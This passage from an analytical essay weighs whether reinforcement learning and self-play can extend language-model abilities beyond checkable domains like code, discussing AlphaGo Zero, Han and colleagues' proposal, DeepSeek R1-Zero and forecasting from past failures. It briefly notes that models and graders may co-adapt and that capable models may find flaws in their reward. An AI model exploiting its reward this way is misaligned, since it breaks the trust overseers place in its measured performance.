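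This brings back much of what Sutskever liked about self-play, including the automatic curriculum. It works because running a program in the interpreter shows exactly what the program does. Like the older self-play, though, it can't teach a model facts that its checker doesn't cover, such as whether a legal argument would persuade a judge. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about such things, but practising on code will not correct any mistakes they learned from it.

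Self-generated practice can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Yang and colleagues warn that the tasks may lose their variety, that errors in a generated environment may train the model incorrectly, and that a model and its grader may adapt to each other while performance on independent tests stops improving. KataGo had a similar weakness in Go, where copies of the program shared a blind spot. An outsider could at least expose that mistake by winning the game, but there may be no such clear signal when a model generates both the problem and the standard for judging it.

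### Should training begin with rewards?

Han and colleagues draw a different lesson from AlphaGo Zero, which became stronger than the original AlphaGo without training on human games. They argue that language models are still at the original AlphaGo's stage because they imitate people before any RL, and that predicting human text gives them habits that later RL can't fully undo. In their view, general intelligence requires RL from the beginning.

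Han and colleagues tested this on a 9×9 Go board. An agent that learned only by RL won 100% of its games against one that had only imitated expert players. It won 66% against an agent that had imitated experts and then trained by RL with a mild penalty for moving away from what it had first learned, and 92% when that penalty was stronger. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, imitation followed by RL could end up as good as RL alone, so their Go result is mainly about how tightly RL ties a system to its starting point.

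DeepSeek used only a small penalty for departing from a reference model and replaced that reference every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move a long way from where it began. Yue and colleagues left the penalty out when they compared RL algorithms, and still found no sign that RL had expanded what the model could solve. When they added a small penalty, the one-attempt score hardly changed but pass@128 fell sharply. Han and colleagues therefore seem right that the penalty narrows what a model can do, but removing it was not enough to make RL expand that range.

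Their experiment with a language model gives even less support to RL from the start. They trained a small pretrained model to choose perpendicular vectors from a list. With RL alone, it scored 93% on new questions. When it first learned to imitate bare answers, it scored only 80% after RL, because it had stopped working through the problem step by step. This is a good reason to avoid training a model on answers without reasoning. But both versions began with pretraining, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether pretraining itself is harmful.

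The main difficulty with Han and colleagues' proposal is exploration. A language model chooses each token from about 40,000 options. If only one sequence of 20 tokens earned a reward, a random model would find it about once in $10^{92}$ attempts. In practice many sequences would be acceptable, but random text almost never answers a question. Han and colleagues agree that RL from scratch in natural language is infeasible. They propose teaching reasoning on artificial tasks with far fewer symbols, then transferring those skills to language. This is close to Sutskever's plan to raise agents in a simulation and then give them useful work, and it depends on the kind of transfer that the hide-and-seek experiment failed to produce. They accept that their artificial tasks might be too narrow.

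For now, the original AlphaGo is probably a better model for language than AlphaZero, because random text does not earn rewards the way random moves do in self-play. Silver and Sutton also treat human data as a starting point. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, which The Decoder describes as a pretrained language model combined with AlphaZero's algorithm. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 human proofs, then generated 100 million more through RL. They see imitation as a first step that an agent can later outgrow, which is plausible where there is a reliable way to check whether the agent has done better than people.

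### Two inferences from the same failure

A sceptic can point out that capable people made much the same argument in 2017. They had an impressive demonstration, growing computing power and an answer to most objections, and they were still wrong about robotics and general agents. The sceptic would therefore discount today's argument.

Some discount is fair, but a single failure can't justify a large one. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed as

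$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

where $s$ is the number of successes so far in $n$ attempts. With no attempts on record it gives one half, and after one failure it gives one third. The rule is crude, and here the two attempts differ in ways that bear directly on why the first one failed. Evidence about present systems should count for much more. Astra's performance on unfamiliar games, for example, is something that no RL agent of the earlier period came close to matching.

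The opposite inference is that the old argument failed because the agents lacked prior knowledge, which language models now have. Shunyu Yao's account of the history suggests this, and it explains a lot. A pretrained model finds its first rewards easily and can follow instructions without a separate training run for each task. R1-Zero could not have improved as it did if it had started from randomly initialized weights.

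But a prior only removes the obstacles that came from not having one. A laboratory still has to find a way to score a legal strategy, speed up the results of a fitness plan, or build an accurate copy of a workplace. A more capable model may even be better at finding flaws in its reward. Silver and Sutton also want agents to keep learning over months or years, which Go never required, and they observe that language models typically carry little or nothing from one task to the next. They believe today's technology is a sufficient foundation for solving this. They may be right, but Sutskever also believed in 2017 that the missing ideas would follow once researchers had enough computing power.

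The second inference is therefore better, but it justifies a narrower conclusion than its supporters usually draw. The failure of RL from scratch gives little reason to expect RL on language models to stall in programming, or in other work that a computer can check quickly and easily, but much stronger reason to doubt forecasts that extend gains in such work to every field on the same schedule. Sutskever's forecasts were most wrong about robotics, where experience was slow to collect and success was hard to define, and much of the work people do has both problems.
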